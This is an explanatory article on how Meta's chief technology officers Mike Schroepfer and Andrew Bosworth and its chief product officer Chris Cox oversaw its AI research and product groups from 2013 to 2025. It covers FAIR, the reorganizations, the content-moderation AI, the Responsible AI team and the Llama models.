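# Meta's chief technology officers and chief product officer as overseers of its AI units

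## Mike Schroepfer and the growth of Facebook's AI research, 2013 to 2022

Meta Platforms, which was called Facebook until October 2021, owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It has run an AI laboratory since December 2013. For most of that time, the heads of its AI units have reported to either the chief technology officer or the chief product officer, both of whom report to Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive.

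The chief technology officer oversees the technology the company expects to need in later years and many of the engineers who build it. Facebook's own description of the post gave artificial intelligence and virtual reality as examples. The chief product officer is responsible for what goes into the apps and how people use them. It matters which executive oversees an AI unit because, in a company of this kind, that executive usually argues for the unit's budget, decides how many people it can hire and how much computing power it gets, and has a say in what it releases to the public. Zuckerberg can overrule any of this, and he often dealt with the AI teams himself.

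Mike Schroepfer came from the browser maker Mozilla in 2008 to run Facebook's engineering, and was chief technology officer from 2013 to 2022. Andrew Bosworth, who once led the advertising organization and then the virtual-reality division, succeeded him. Chris Cox, the longtime chief product officer, oversaw Meta's main generative AI group from 2023. Yann LeCun, the founding director of Facebook's AI research laboratory, also reported to Cox for a time, according to a Reuters story excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Plans To Exit To Launch Startup*.

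### Founding the laboratory

Schroepfer joined Facebook in 2008 and rejected the idea of a laboratory until 2013, he recalled in a post quoted in *Where Facebook AI research moves next* (2018). In the same article, LeCun recalled that the company had no research laboratory and worked on engineering projects with deadlines of six months or less.

Two things seem to have changed Schroepfer's mind. The first was a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, which beat every existing system at recognizing images in 2012. Schroepfer described this as the turning point in a 2020 interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Facebook's CTO Is at War With Bad Content*. The second was Facebook's own success with models that predicted which users would click on which advertisements. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a manager who had come from Microsoft Research in 2012, built them, and the news feed team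 wanted the same methods for ranking posts. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes how Zuckerberg and Schroepfer then decided to invest heavily in AI, internet connectivity and virtual reality. Schroepfer was still presenting those three fields as the company's long-term roadmap at a Lisbon conference in November 2016, according to *Facebook CTO Explains AI's Role in Long-Term Roadmap* (Preimesberger, 2016).

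LeCun, a New York University professor, had invented the convolutional network, the type of neural network then used for most image recognition. He told ML Ball, who interviewed him for the university, that Facebook first called him and the Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio for advice on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. That call led him to Schroepfer. LeCun said he was happy where he was, refused to leave New York, and gave Facebook the names of other candidates. Zuckerberg then spoke to him by phone and later in person, and the company accepted his terms, which were to stay in New York and keep a part-time post at the university. In Popular Science's 2015 article *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, LeCun recalled being offered something close to "carte blanche" to build the best AI laboratory in the world.

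Facebook announced the appointment on 9 December 2013, with teams planned for New York, London and its headquarters in Menlo Park, California. Lever (2013), in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, noted that Zuckerberg had told investors in October about an AI research working group formed the month before. Facebook named the new laboratory Facebook AI Research (FAIR).

Zuckerberg supplied much of the ambition for Facebook's AI research and much of the final persuasion in recruiting. A 2019 *New York Times* profile of Schroepfer by Cade Metz and Mike Isaac, reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes the two men trying to recruit Clément Farabet at a research conference in Lake Tahoe in December 2013. Zuckerberg paced the hotel suite in his socks and made the case for AI, while Schroepfer sat on the couch and occasionally backed him up. Farabet turned them down. But Schroepfer was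 talking to LeCun before Zuckerberg was, and he had to make a research laboratory work in a company that had never had one. He went on to hire dozens of researchers from places like Google and the University of Montreal, when the field's stars were paid millions of dollars over a few years.

### Two groups, one for research and one for products

Schroepfer and Zuckerberg set up a second group alongside FAIR, called Applied Machine Learning (AML), to turn research into features of Facebook's products. Quiñonero Candela took charge of AML about three months after LeCun's appointment. Both groups reported to Schroepfer.

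The split let each side work at its own pace. LeCun wanted long-term goals, freedom for researchers to choose their problems, and open publication, partly because he thought nobody could recruit top people without them. AML worked on features users could see. By 2015 its language group was supplying translations to 330 million people, according to Popular Science. AML also built FBLearner Flow, an internal platform that let engineers with little AI experience train and deploy a model within days. Hao found that by mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using the platform and had trained over a million models on it. Those models served advertising, image recognition and content moderation, so although FAIR was more famous, AML probably had the larger effect on the company's daily business in these years.

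FAIR stayed small for its reputation. In 2015 it had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers, most of them in New York and Menlo Park. The Paris office that Facebook (2015) announced that June began with about five people. When the Montreal laboratory opened in September 2017, the three older sites had "more than 100 scientists" (LeCun, 2017, *Expanding Facebook AI Research to Montreal*). Counts from January 2018 range from roughly 100 to the 130 given in Telecompaper's *Facebook hires IBM exec to lead AI research division* (2018). By July 2018 the figure was about 170, according to Vanian's *Facebook's Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs* (2018). By the end of that year FAIR had added Tel Aviv, Seattle, Pittsburgh and London, bringing it to eight sites.

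FAIR's most widely used product was PyTorch, a free framework for other researchers to build and train neural networks. A handful of people at the laboratory started the project and announced it at the start of 2017. Version 1.0 followed in 2018 and made it easier to move a model from an experiment into a working product. Facebook's account of the laboratory's first five years, published in December 2018, also lists fastText, a fast text classifier from 2016 that the company ran in 19 languages, and Mask R-CNN, a 2017 method for finding and outlining the objects in a picture. Facebook later used that work to build tools for detecting objectionable images.

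The same account gives an example of the two groups working together. FAIR found a way to train a standard image-recognition network in under an hour, about ten times faster than before. AML then trained networks on as many as 3.5 billion public images, using the hashtags people had attached to them as rough labels, and reached 85.4 percent accuracy, the best published result at the time. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* describes a less successful effort, a text-based assistant named M that LeCun called FAIR's biggest project. M relied on human workers behind the scenes and reached only a small group of users in California before Facebook closed it in January 2018.

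Schroepfer told Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, that he still judged FAIR by its effect on Facebook's products, but gave it more time than he would give a product team. By then FAIR could easily meet that standard, since PyTorch, translation and image recognition were all in daily use.

### The reorganization of January 2018

Until January 2018, LeCun and Quiñonero Candela each reported directly to Schroepfer. Facebook then created the post of vice president of AI and appointed Jérôme Pesenti, who had led development of the Watson system at IBM and then run an AI startup. Pesenti reported to Schroepfer, and Quartz wrote that LeCun and Quiñonero Candela would now report to Pesenti.

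LeCun became chief AI scientist and kept control of the direction of FAIR's research, while Pesenti took over its day-to-day running. AML's infrastructure engineers, who kept the company's AI systems running fast enough, moved to Facebook's general infrastructure division. The rest of AML was to work more closely with FAIR on long-term projects.

LeCun told Quartz that the change was made because the two groups had been reporting to a chief technology officer "who no longer has the bandwidth to take care of that". AI had spread into so many products that somebody had to oversee all of it full time. Schroepfer, as Analytics India Magazine reported, said Facebook was increasing its investment in AI to keep users safe and to build virtual- and augmented-reality products. The two explanations are compatible, because Schroepfer also had engineering, infrastructure and virtual reality to run, and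 AI was beginning to need more time than he could give it.

Accounts differ on whether Pesenti replaced LeCun. Quartz wrote that he succeeded LeCun as head of the research organization, and SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook* called him LeCun's "replacement". LeCun disputed this, saying that Pesenti was taking a newly created job, not becoming director of FAIR, and that the laboratory's management had changed months earlier. Two details support his account. A company post from September 2017 already gives LeCun's title as "Chief AI Scientist", though Facebook may have edited the byline later. A Facebook spokesman also said, in a CNBC report carried by the South China Morning Post, that several of FAIR's leaders would report to Pesenti, which suggests that he was placed above the laboratory's managers. But the same spokesman confirmed that LeCun was leaving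 the director's post, and LeCun told Quartz that he was "quite happy" to hand over the management of more than a hundred researchers.

The new layer also brought a different outlook. Facebook had founded FAIR partly to work toward human-level intelligence, a goal that Facebook (2019) repeated in its review of 2018. Pesenti disliked the usual name for it, artificial general intelligence. "I don't believe in AGI," he told Kahn; he preferred narrower aims, such as software that learns from less data or carries a skill from one task to another. It is unclear whether this changed what researchers did. Six months after his arrival, Facebook (2018) still promised them "the freedom to control their own agenda".

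### AI against harmful content

By then much of the applied work went into finding unwanted material on Facebook, a purpose nobody had planned in 2013. After the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, Zuckerberg asked AML what it could do about terrorism on Facebook, according to a person who spoke to Metz and Isaac. The team used FAIR's technology to build a tool that identified posts about the Islamic State or al-Qaida that were likely to break the rules and sent them to human reviewers. After the 2016 US election, when Facebook was being criticized over misinformation, the company assigned more engineers to finding unwanted material of all kinds. By mid-2017 this was AML's largest task.

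Schroepfer led the effort and became its public face. In April 2018 he answered questions from a British parliamentary committee for more than four hours about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. But the crisis helped him justify FAIR. He told Kahn that it had "created urgency" and a much clearer route from research to use.

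In 2019 Schroepfer told Metz and Isaac that Facebook automatically removed 96 percent of the nudity on the site and caught 51 percent of the hate speech. The company later raised the hate-speech figure to 65 percent. In 2020 he told IEEE Spectrum that AI had detected 88.8 percent of the hate speech Facebook removed in the first quarter, up from 80.2 percent a quarter earlier. The 2019 percentages are probably also shares of what Facebook removed, though Metz and Isaac's profile presents them as shares of all the nudity and hate speech on the site.

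That ratio compares software with other ways of finding posts, such as complaints from users, and excludes hateful posts that nobody found. Facebook took action on 9.6 million pieces of hate speech in that quarter, so its software found roughly 8.5 million of them first. The software would have caught 85 percent of all hate speech if users had posted 10 million pieces, and 17 percent if they had posted 50 million. Schroepfer's figure would have been 88.8 percent in both cases. The ratio also leaves out posts that the software removed by mistake.

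Civil rights groups also wanted Facebook to go much further against hate and disinformation, as did independent auditors who reported in July 2020. Divisive posts by politicians were a particular grievance. A detection rate does not address that complaint, because it covers only content that breaks the company's existing rules. Schroepfer replied that his systems could adapt to a change of policy without much technical work. That was a reasonable point, but the critics objected to the policy itself.

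Hao's deeper objection was to Facebook's ranking models, which promoted whatever drew comments and shares. Inflammatory posts drew plenty of both, and a chart Zuckerberg published in 2018 showed that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the rules. On this view, the filters were removing the kind of posts that the ranking system promoted, and any harmful post they missed would be shown to more people. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who worked with Facebook on manipulated images, told Hao that the company did "just enough to be able to put the press release out". A task force that Cox formed in 2017 had run into the same problem. It found that maximizing engagement went along with political polarization, and that reducing polarization would reduce engagement. Facebook did not adopt most of its proposals. Schroepfer's engineers could build a better detector, but it seems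 he could not have decided alone what the news feed promoted.

Schroepfer was fairly candid about the technology's limits. He told IEEE Spectrum that nudity was the easy case because a system needs no language or culture to recognize it, whereas a remark about a mosque could be harmless one week and terrible the week after a massacre. He had in mind the March 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The company's systems failed to flag the video because it was filmed from the killer's viewpoint and was unlike anything in their training data. In the 2019 profile, Schroepfer said of harmful posts, "It's never going to go to zero." A year later he said that he did not see full automation "coming anytime soon" and had no plans to cut the 35,000 people who then worked on content review and safety.

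Zuckerberg sounded more confident, telling Congress in 2018 that AI tools would be able to detect hate speech within five to ten years. Schroepfer was optimistic about particular methods, including self-supervised learning, in which a system creates its own training tasks from raw text, for instance by hiding a word and guessing it, so that people no longer have to label every example. He also praised a single model that could detect hate speech in 40 languages and improved most on the older one-language models where examples were scarce. He had also started to plan for abuse before it arrived. In September 2019 he told Fortune that deepfakes, realistic fake videos, were not yet a clear problem on the platform, but that he would rather have tools he did not need than be unprepared again. In the same interview he said of the wider attacks on the company that "the criticism is warranted".

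### The origin of the Responsible AI team

In the spring of 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Schroepfer asked Quiñonero Candela to start a team that would examine how Facebook's algorithms affected society. The team began with five people as the Society and AI Lab. In 2020 it merged with a group working on data privacy and became the Responsible AI team.

The team's members first hoped to write guidelines for the product teams and, in time, to be able to stop projects that broke them. According to Hao, they got few resources until after President Trump and other Republicans accused the platforms of bias against conservatives in August 2018. Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela the next month, for the first time since the team's creation, and bias in AI models became its top priority. The team got more money and staff, and developed Fairness Flow, a tool that lets engineers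 check whether a model is equally accurate for different groups of people, such as speakers with different accents. Use of the tool was largely optional, and no team working directly on the news feed or advertising had to run it.

Hao argues that leaders chose to focus on bias because that work protected the company's growth and might help it avoid regulation, while work on misinformation would have reduced engagement. She reports that Schroepfer expected Congress to legislate on algorithmic discrimination. Facebook rejected her reading, and a spokesperson said the company built the team "because it was the right thing to do". Motives are difficult to establish from outside, and some of Hao's evidence comes from unnamed former employees. The gap in the team's remit is easier to check. Hao went through Facebook's full list of related projects and found no team with a mandate to change the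 recommendation systems to limit misinformation.

A Facebook spokesperson told her that no single team did such work because the company did not operate that way. But Schroepfer had told her earlier that a dedicated central team was "best practice" for any important area that was moving fast and still poorly defined, and that the company would still need one even as product teams took over more of the work. His successor took the opposite approach in 2022 and broke up the central AI organization.

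### The handover to Bosworth

On 22 September 2021 Zuckerberg told employees that Schroepfer would step down the following year and Bosworth would replace him. By then the role had become very broad. Wagner (2021), in *Facebook chief technology officer Schroepfer to step down*, lists engineering, infrastructure, virtual and augmented reality, and a blockchain and finance unit under Schroepfer, but calls his oversight of AI his most central role. The announcement came a week after the *Wall Street Journal* published a series of reports on the company's struggles with Covid-19 misinformation and human trafficking on its platforms.

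As the new chief technology officer, Bosworth would keep running the virtual-reality division, and Zuckerberg said a few more groups would join it over the next year. Bosworth would therefore have a large business to build in addition to the AI organization, which Schroepfer had once lacked the time to supervise directly. Schroepfer left the post in March 2022 and became a part-time senior fellow to help recruit technical staff and develop the company's AI work. In 2023 he launched Gigascale Capital, which invests in climate technology.

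## Andrew Bosworth and the decentralization of 2022

Bosworth had been chief technology officer for about three months when Meta broke up the central AI organization that Pesenti had run since 2018. Meta (2022) announced the change on 2 June in *Building with AI across all of Meta*, a post that Bosworth signed. The research laboratory went to Reality Labs, the headset and glasses division he already led, and much of the applied work went to Meta's product groups.

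### Where the teams went

FAIR became part of Reality Labs Research but kept its mission and its leaders, LeCun, Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes. Its initials now stood for Fundamental AI Research, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI research becomes part of Metaverse's Reality Labs division*. AI4AR, which built AI tools for augmented and virtual reality, also moved to Reality Labs and joined the headset team.

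The AI for Product teams, which worked on harmful content, recommendations, advertising and commerce, joined product engineering. The Responsible AI team joined Social Impact. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a newsletter analysis, describes Social Impact as making tools for nonprofits that use Meta's platforms. Bosworth also mentioned a team called AI Platform as part of the old organization but did not say where it would go.

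The product groups received their AI teams on the condition that they pay for work that advanced the technology as well as the upkeep of existing systems. Meta called these teams AI Innovation Centers. Pineau would also lead a new group of AI leaders from across the company that would evaluate Meta's overall progress in AI. In the post, Bosworth set no minimum budget for the centers and did not say what Pineau could do if a product group neglected them.

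### The "last mile"

Bosworth justified the change by arguing that a central AI organization stops working well "when the last mile proves to be too far" for the product teams it supplies. The last mile is the work of turning a model that performs well in a central team's tests into part of a product. A central team might develop a better method for ranking advertisements, but the advertising engineers would then have to fit it to their own data and make it run fast enough, and they might not understand it well enough to do this. The handover is unnecessary if the people who developed the method work in the advertising group.

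Much of this reasoning was Pesenti's. Bosworth wrote that Pesenti had seen how hard it was for a central organization to integrate deeply with the products, and had put the plan in place over several months. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* also reported that Pesenti "helped design the new structure", which did not include his job. He left in mid-June. It is unclear whether Bosworth or Pesenti chose to move FAIR into Reality Labs.

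*Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* made a more general argument for the plan. It argued that a central team helps a company share lessons and set standards when a technology is new, and that business units learn to manage the technology themselves as it matures. It cited similar moves at Microsoft and Google, and a *Wall Street Journal* figure that 37 percent of large AI companies had a central AI group in 2019. The figure is weak support because it doesn't measure how well those groups worked.

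Erick Brethenoux, the lead AI analyst at the research firm Gartner, was surprised by the decision. He told Data Center Knowledge that Meta was "doing something that my clients have done before but have come away from". His most experienced clients had settled on a mixture of central and local teams. Meta's plan was closer to that mixture than his comment suggests, since FAIR remained a single group and Pineau's group covered the whole company. But a central group that can only evaluate has fairly little power to restrain product managers with their own budgets and deadlines.

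In its new position, FAIR also risked having to shift its research toward headsets, because Reality Labs existed to build the metaverse, Meta's project for shared virtual worlds. Schroepfer welcomed the link, writing on Twitter that the metaverse "will be the way most of us interact with AI every day". That forecast was wrong, at least for the years that followed. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) describes an AI assistant that people reached mainly through Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. By December 2022 Bosworth was also defending the division's spending against what Meta's *Why we still believe in the future* (2022) called "a perfect storm of skepticism".

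There is little sign that Reality Labs changed what FAIR studied, and the laboratory's best-known work of the period was on language models, which had no particular connection with headsets. The bigger problem was probably a lack of attention. Meta had no serious plans for a consumer chatbot before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it had no product team to turn research on language models into a product. Bosworth told Semafor in December 2023 that the company had known for three or four years that these models mattered, but that they "still felt like infrastructure". When ChatGPT arrived, he said, "it still snuck up on us".

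In the same interview, he contrasted large language models with earlier AI systems, which started with a product that worked without AI, such as an unranked news feed, and used data from that product to train a model. That was a good reason to put AI engineers next to products. A large language model learns from general text before any product exists, and a single model can serve many products, which partly explains why the 2022 structure fitted generative AI so badly. In February 2023, only eight months after the reorganization, Zuckerberg began gathering people from across the company into one generative AI group. The last-mile argument may still have been right for advertising and recommendations, though outsiders can hardly tell how much the new structure helped there.

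### Galactica and the first LLaMA

FAIR reported to Bosworth until January 2024, when Zuckerberg moved it to Cox. Its first widely noticed language model under Bosworth was Galactica, which it built for scientists. *Galactica* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, describes training it on a curated collection of scientific material instead of unfiltered web text. The largest version had 120 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. It solved 20.4 percent of the problems in a mathematics test called MATH, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 8.8 percent.

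Meta put a demonstration of Galactica online in November 2022 and withdrew it on its third day. Users had found that it produced confident falsehoods, including citations of papers that did not exist and text on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Pineau later told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta took it down "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said the researchers had meant to share a research project, but the public had expected a finished product. She maintained that Galactica fabricated less than other models.

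Bosworth disagreed with the withdrawal. "If it had been up to me, I would have left it," he told AFP in an interview published by The Star in October 2023 as *Meta technology chief defends tech titan's AI strategy* (2023). He argued that Meta had warned users the chatbot could say anything, and that rivals had kept their own flawed chatbots online. His remark implies that the decision was not his, although the laboratory belonged to his division. Goldman attributes the shutdown to Meta's researchers, and it is unclear whether any executive ordered it. Bosworth was speaking eleven months after the withdrawal, when ChatGPT's success had made it look timid, so his comment is poor evidence of what he argued at the time.

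The next model came from FAIR's researchers in Paris, who called it Genesis. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta's legal and policy teams resisted releasing it openly, fearing that people would misuse it and Meta would be blamed. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that it could attract regulators' attention. LeCun had urged him to match OpenAI, and in late January 2023 Zuckerberg told his executives that he would reorganize parts of the company around AI. Meta renamed the model LLaMA and released it on 24 February.

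Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) lists four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens each, which are words or pieces of words. It trained smaller models on more text so that other researchers could run and adapt them more cheaply. After Galactica, Meta was careful about access, ruling out commercial use in the license and requiring researchers to apply individually. About a week after the release, somebody posted a link to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights, but told Fortune (2023) that it would not give up open research. In June two US senators warned Zuckerberg in a letter that criminals could use the model for fraud and malware.

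It is unclear what Bosworth argued before the release or whether he helped build the model. Goldman reports that after the leak, developers who wanted an open version wrote directly to Bosworth, Zuckerberg and LeCun, and that these messages led to weekly calls in which Meta's leaders debated what to do. LeCun and Pineau pushed for open release. Zuckerberg sided with them, and in July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use. There is no record of which side Bosworth took on those calls, though by December he was defending the policy in public.

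FAIR also lost people to the AI boom it had helped start. Bosworth told Semafor that the French startup Mistral was "a team of people who built Llama". He called such departures "the natural way of things" when a new technology arrives, and said Meta's recruiting was going well.

### The end of the Responsible AI team

The Responsible AI team lasted about seventeen months after its move to Social Impact. Fortune (2022) reported that in September 2022 Meta closed a separate group, the Responsible Innovation team, which had looked for ethical problems in the company's products. The Responsible AI team lost some members to layoffs in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

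In November 2023 the technology publication The Information reported, from an internal post, that Meta was splitting up what was left of its Responsible AI team, and the company confirmed it. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) cites a Meta spokesperson as saying that most members would go to the generative AI group and the others to AI infrastructure. Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* carried the company's statement that the team's members would continue to work on preventing harm from AI. The spokesman Jon Carvill said in The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* that the changes would let Meta "better scale to meet our future needs".

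Breaking up the team applied the reasoning behind the June 2022 decentralization to safety work, and that reasoning has some merit. Specialists who sit with the engineers building a model can catch problems early, and the old team had struggled to get product groups to use its tools. But a reviewer inside the generative AI group answers to managers who want to release the model. The team's founding members had hoped to be able to stop harmful projects, which is harder to do from inside the group that runs them. Bosworth announced the team's move in 2022, but there is no clear evidence that he helped decide to break it up.

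### Bosworth's views on AI, 2022 to 2024

Bosworth was most enthusiastic about what AI could do for his own division. In his year-end essay, *Living in the Future*, Bosworth (2023) called AI and the metaverse Meta's two long-term bets and wrote that they had begun to intersect. His main example was the Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. Meta had designed them for photographs, calls and music, and started work on an AI assistant for them only about six months before he spoke to Semafor. By the time of that interview, he considered the assistant their best feature.

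The assistant also changed the order in which Bosworth expected the technology to arrive. In *Where Meta is going next with AI and AR* (2023), a December interview, he said he had expected glasses to show virtual objects first and interpret the wearer's surroundings later, but now the second ability might come first. This was convenient for Reality Labs, because full augmented-reality glasses were running a year or two late and the displays in its best prototype were far too expensive to sell. Simpler glasses with a good assistant gave the division something useful to offer in the meantime.

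He went into more detail in June 2024 with Matthew Ball, in *Interviewing Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the Metaverse, VR/AR, AI*. His engineers had long planned a program they sometimes called the conductor, which would work out what the wearer was trying to do and, for instance, move a text aside when someone came up to talk. They had expected to build it from hand-written rules and specially collected data, and thought it would be right about 80 percent of the time. Bosworth now thought it would do much better. He also hoped people would create virtual worlds by describing them in plain language, an idea he had raised in April 2023. He admitted the models could not yet do this in three dimensions.

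In December 2023, Bosworth defended the open release of models on mostly practical grounds. Outside developers had improved PyTorch and built tools for it that Meta then used, and he expected the same from Llama, which by then had 100 million downloads. If somebody else's open model was better, he told Semafor, "your punishment is you get to use a better model". He accepted some limits. Meta held back certain work because of the data behind it or for safety reasons, and Llama 2's license required the largest companies to negotiate with Meta, which he justified as a guard against free riders.

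Bosworth was much less worried about risk than many people in the field. In spring 2023, Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for a halt to work on more powerful models. Bosworth rejected the idea in a Nikkei Asia interview quoted in *Three of Meta's top execs—including Mark Zuckerberg—are now spending most* (Pringle, 2023). He called a halt unrealistic and said it would not work because "you have to understand how technology evolves before you can know how to protect" people from it. He took a similar view of Galactica, which he would have left online with a warning. His argument supports studying new models, but it does not settle how much a company should learn about a model before releasing it.

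By December he was calling much of the anxiety about language models "pretty misplaced". He considered such a model an "associative database" with no agency and no ability to reason or plan, and he said these systems were not on a path to acquiring those abilities. He also saw diminishing returns from making them larger, and did not expect artificial general intelligence within a decade. His prediction about reasoning and planning proved wrong, since later language models learned to do both well enough to carry out long tasks on their own. Even in 2023, his argument addressed only some critics' concerns. The senators who wrote about LLaMA were worried about fraud and malware, and a criminal can use a model for either even if it has no goals of its own.

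Bosworth saw deepfakes as an old problem in a new form. Schroepfer had wanted detection tools ready before fake videos became common. Bosworth doubted that watermarks would help much, because people could forge marks of both authenticity and AI origin. He pointed out that people had lived with unreliable written and spoken accounts for most of history, and that the roughly fifty years in which a photograph was almost certainly real were the exception. He said Meta would do what it could to keep users informed, but there were "real limits to what you can do here".

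Bosworth was more combative about privacy law. He wanted smart glasses to remind wearers of the names of people they had already met, if those people consented, but told Semafor that biometric laws in Texas and Illinois prevented it. "I think these are bad laws," he said. The public worried about glasses that could identify strangers, but he did not think anyone was building them.

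## Chris Cox and the generative AI group, 2023 to 2025

Zuckerberg announced the new generative AI group on 27 February 2023, three days after Meta released the first LLaMA. Ahmad Al-Dahle would run it and report to Chris Cox. Al-Dahle had spent 16 years at Apple before he joined Meta in April 2020, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*. Cox joined the company in 2005 as its thirteenth software engineer, helped build the first News Feed and became chief product officer in 2014, according to his official Meta biography, *Chris Cox*.

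### A central group again

The GenAI group partly reversed the reorganization of June 2022, when Bosworth moved Meta's applied AI teams into the product groups. Barinka (2023) reported in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars* that the group would start with dozens of employees from teams "previously scattered throughout the company". Zuckerberg wanted them to begin with text chat in WhatsApp and Messenger, Instagram filters and new ad formats. Later they would develop "AI personas" to help people.

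Meta returned only generative AI to a central group. FAIR stayed under Bosworth, and Zuckerberg did not recall the engineers who worked on recommendations or harmful content. The new group reported to the executive responsible for the apps, which kept it close to the products, as the 2022 plan had intended. But it could now train one language model and supply it to all the apps.

Fortune reported that Bosworth told Nikkei Asia that spring that he, Zuckerberg and Cox were spending "most" of their time on a new AI team, and that Meta would have commercial generative AI by December. The three probably made many of the early decisions together, though Al-Dahle reported only to Cox.

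### FAIR moves to Cox

For most of 2023, Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR, reported to Bosworth, while its generative AI group reported to Cox. In January 2024, Zuckerberg moved FAIR to Cox, so Joelle Pineau and Yann LeCun now reported to him. Heath published Cox's note to staff in *Inside Meta's big AI reorg*. Cox wrote that bringing the two groups closer would give Meta "a more coherent AI research portfolio and roadmap", and that Llama would become Meta's main way to release its progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also promised a simpler route for new research through legal, policy and brand reviews, a practical concern because Meta's lawyers and policy staff had resisted the open release of the first LLaMA a year earlier.

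Zuckerberg told Heath that the idea was Bosworth's. Disagreements over how to align the two groups' research had been going up to both executives, and Bosworth proposed that Cox handle the coordination alone. Bosworth seems to have given up little. Zuckerberg said that FAIR had operated "pretty independently", that he didn't think its leaders had attended Bosworth's staff meetings, and that he didn't expect the change to feel very different.

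Zuckerberg spoke only of bringing the two groups "closer together" in his announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring*, and FAIR was still a separate unit in May 2025. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, overstated the move by calling it a merger and comparing it to Google's merger of its two AI laboratories.

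Meta's stated goal changed more than its structure. Zuckerberg now said that Meta wanted to build general intelligence and release it openly. Kahn recalled that Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI organization until 2022, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble". Kahn thought the new language was partly meant to recruit researchers, and Zuckerberg had more or less said so, telling The Verge that many of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems. He also advertised the computing power they would get, including 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most sought-after processors for training AI models. With its other chips, Meta would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s.

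Having one executive over both groups did not satisfy LeCun. In a *Financial Times* interview summarized in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he complained that FAIR had produced "really cool stuff" while the product teams chose whatever was safe and proven. LeCun was leaving Meta to start a company based on an alternative to language models, so he had reason to think that Meta had backed the wrong research. But Cox had promised in 2024 to bring research and products closer, and LeCun, who founded FAIR, evidently thought this had not happened.

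### Llama 2, Llama 3 and the Meta AI assistant

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in versions of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Kahn credits it to the GenAI group, although the first LLaMA had come from FAIR. He judged it less capable than the best models from OpenAI and Google, but developers liked it because it was cheaper and they could adapt it. In September the group launched the Meta AI assistant and chatbots with celebrity personas.

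Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. By then it had many more competitors, as Goldman (2024) pointed out in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*. A version with 405 billion parameters followed in July as part of Llama 3.1. It was by far the largest model Meta had released, and too large for most developers to run on their own machines.

Cox promoted this work at LlamaCon, Meta's first conference for Llama developers, on 29 April 2025. He said thousands of developers were making tens of thousands of derivative Llama models, and that these models were downloaded hundreds of thousands of times a month. Meta put total downloads of Llama at 1.2 billion, up from 650 million in December 2024, according to Mezha's *Meta reports that its Llama AI models have been downloaded 1.2 billion* (2025). Meta also reported about a billion users for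 its Meta AI assistant.

Both totals are easy to overrate. A developer who fetches five versions of a model for three machines can add fifteen downloads. Meta put its assistant inside apps that billions of people already used, so the billion-user total partly reflects how many people have WhatsApp. Cox's figure for derived models is probably the best evidence that Llama mattered to outsiders, because making a derived model takes some work.

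Huang (2025) reported in *Meta Plays Catch-Up, But Is It Working?* that Meta launched a separate app for the assistant at the conference and previewed a service that would let developers use Llama without downloading it. According to an attendee's account published by AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, Zuckerberg said at the event that open models had been rare a year earlier but now also came from Google, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The wider choice was good for the cause of open models, but developers who wanted one no longer needed Meta's.

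Cox said at a Bloomberg conference in May 2024 that Meta trained its image generator on public photos and text from Instagram and Facebook, not on private posts or things people shared only with friends. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that Meta also trained its Llama 4 language models on information from its own products and services, along with licensed and publicly available material. Excluding private posts protects the most sensitive ones, but it does less for people who posted publicly years before generative AI existed and could hardly have expected this use.

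### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and previewed a much larger one called Behemoth. They were the first Llama models to use a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into separate parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion to process each token of text, because each token goes to one of 128 experts and to another expert that all tokens share. This greatly reduces computation, though the whole model must still be held in memory. Scout also uses 17 billion parameters at a time, out of 109 billion.

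Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta trained Maverick to imitate Behemoth's outputs as well as to learn from ordinary data. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a wide range of tests, and that Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several mathematics and science tests. It also claimed that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, enough for dozens of long books.

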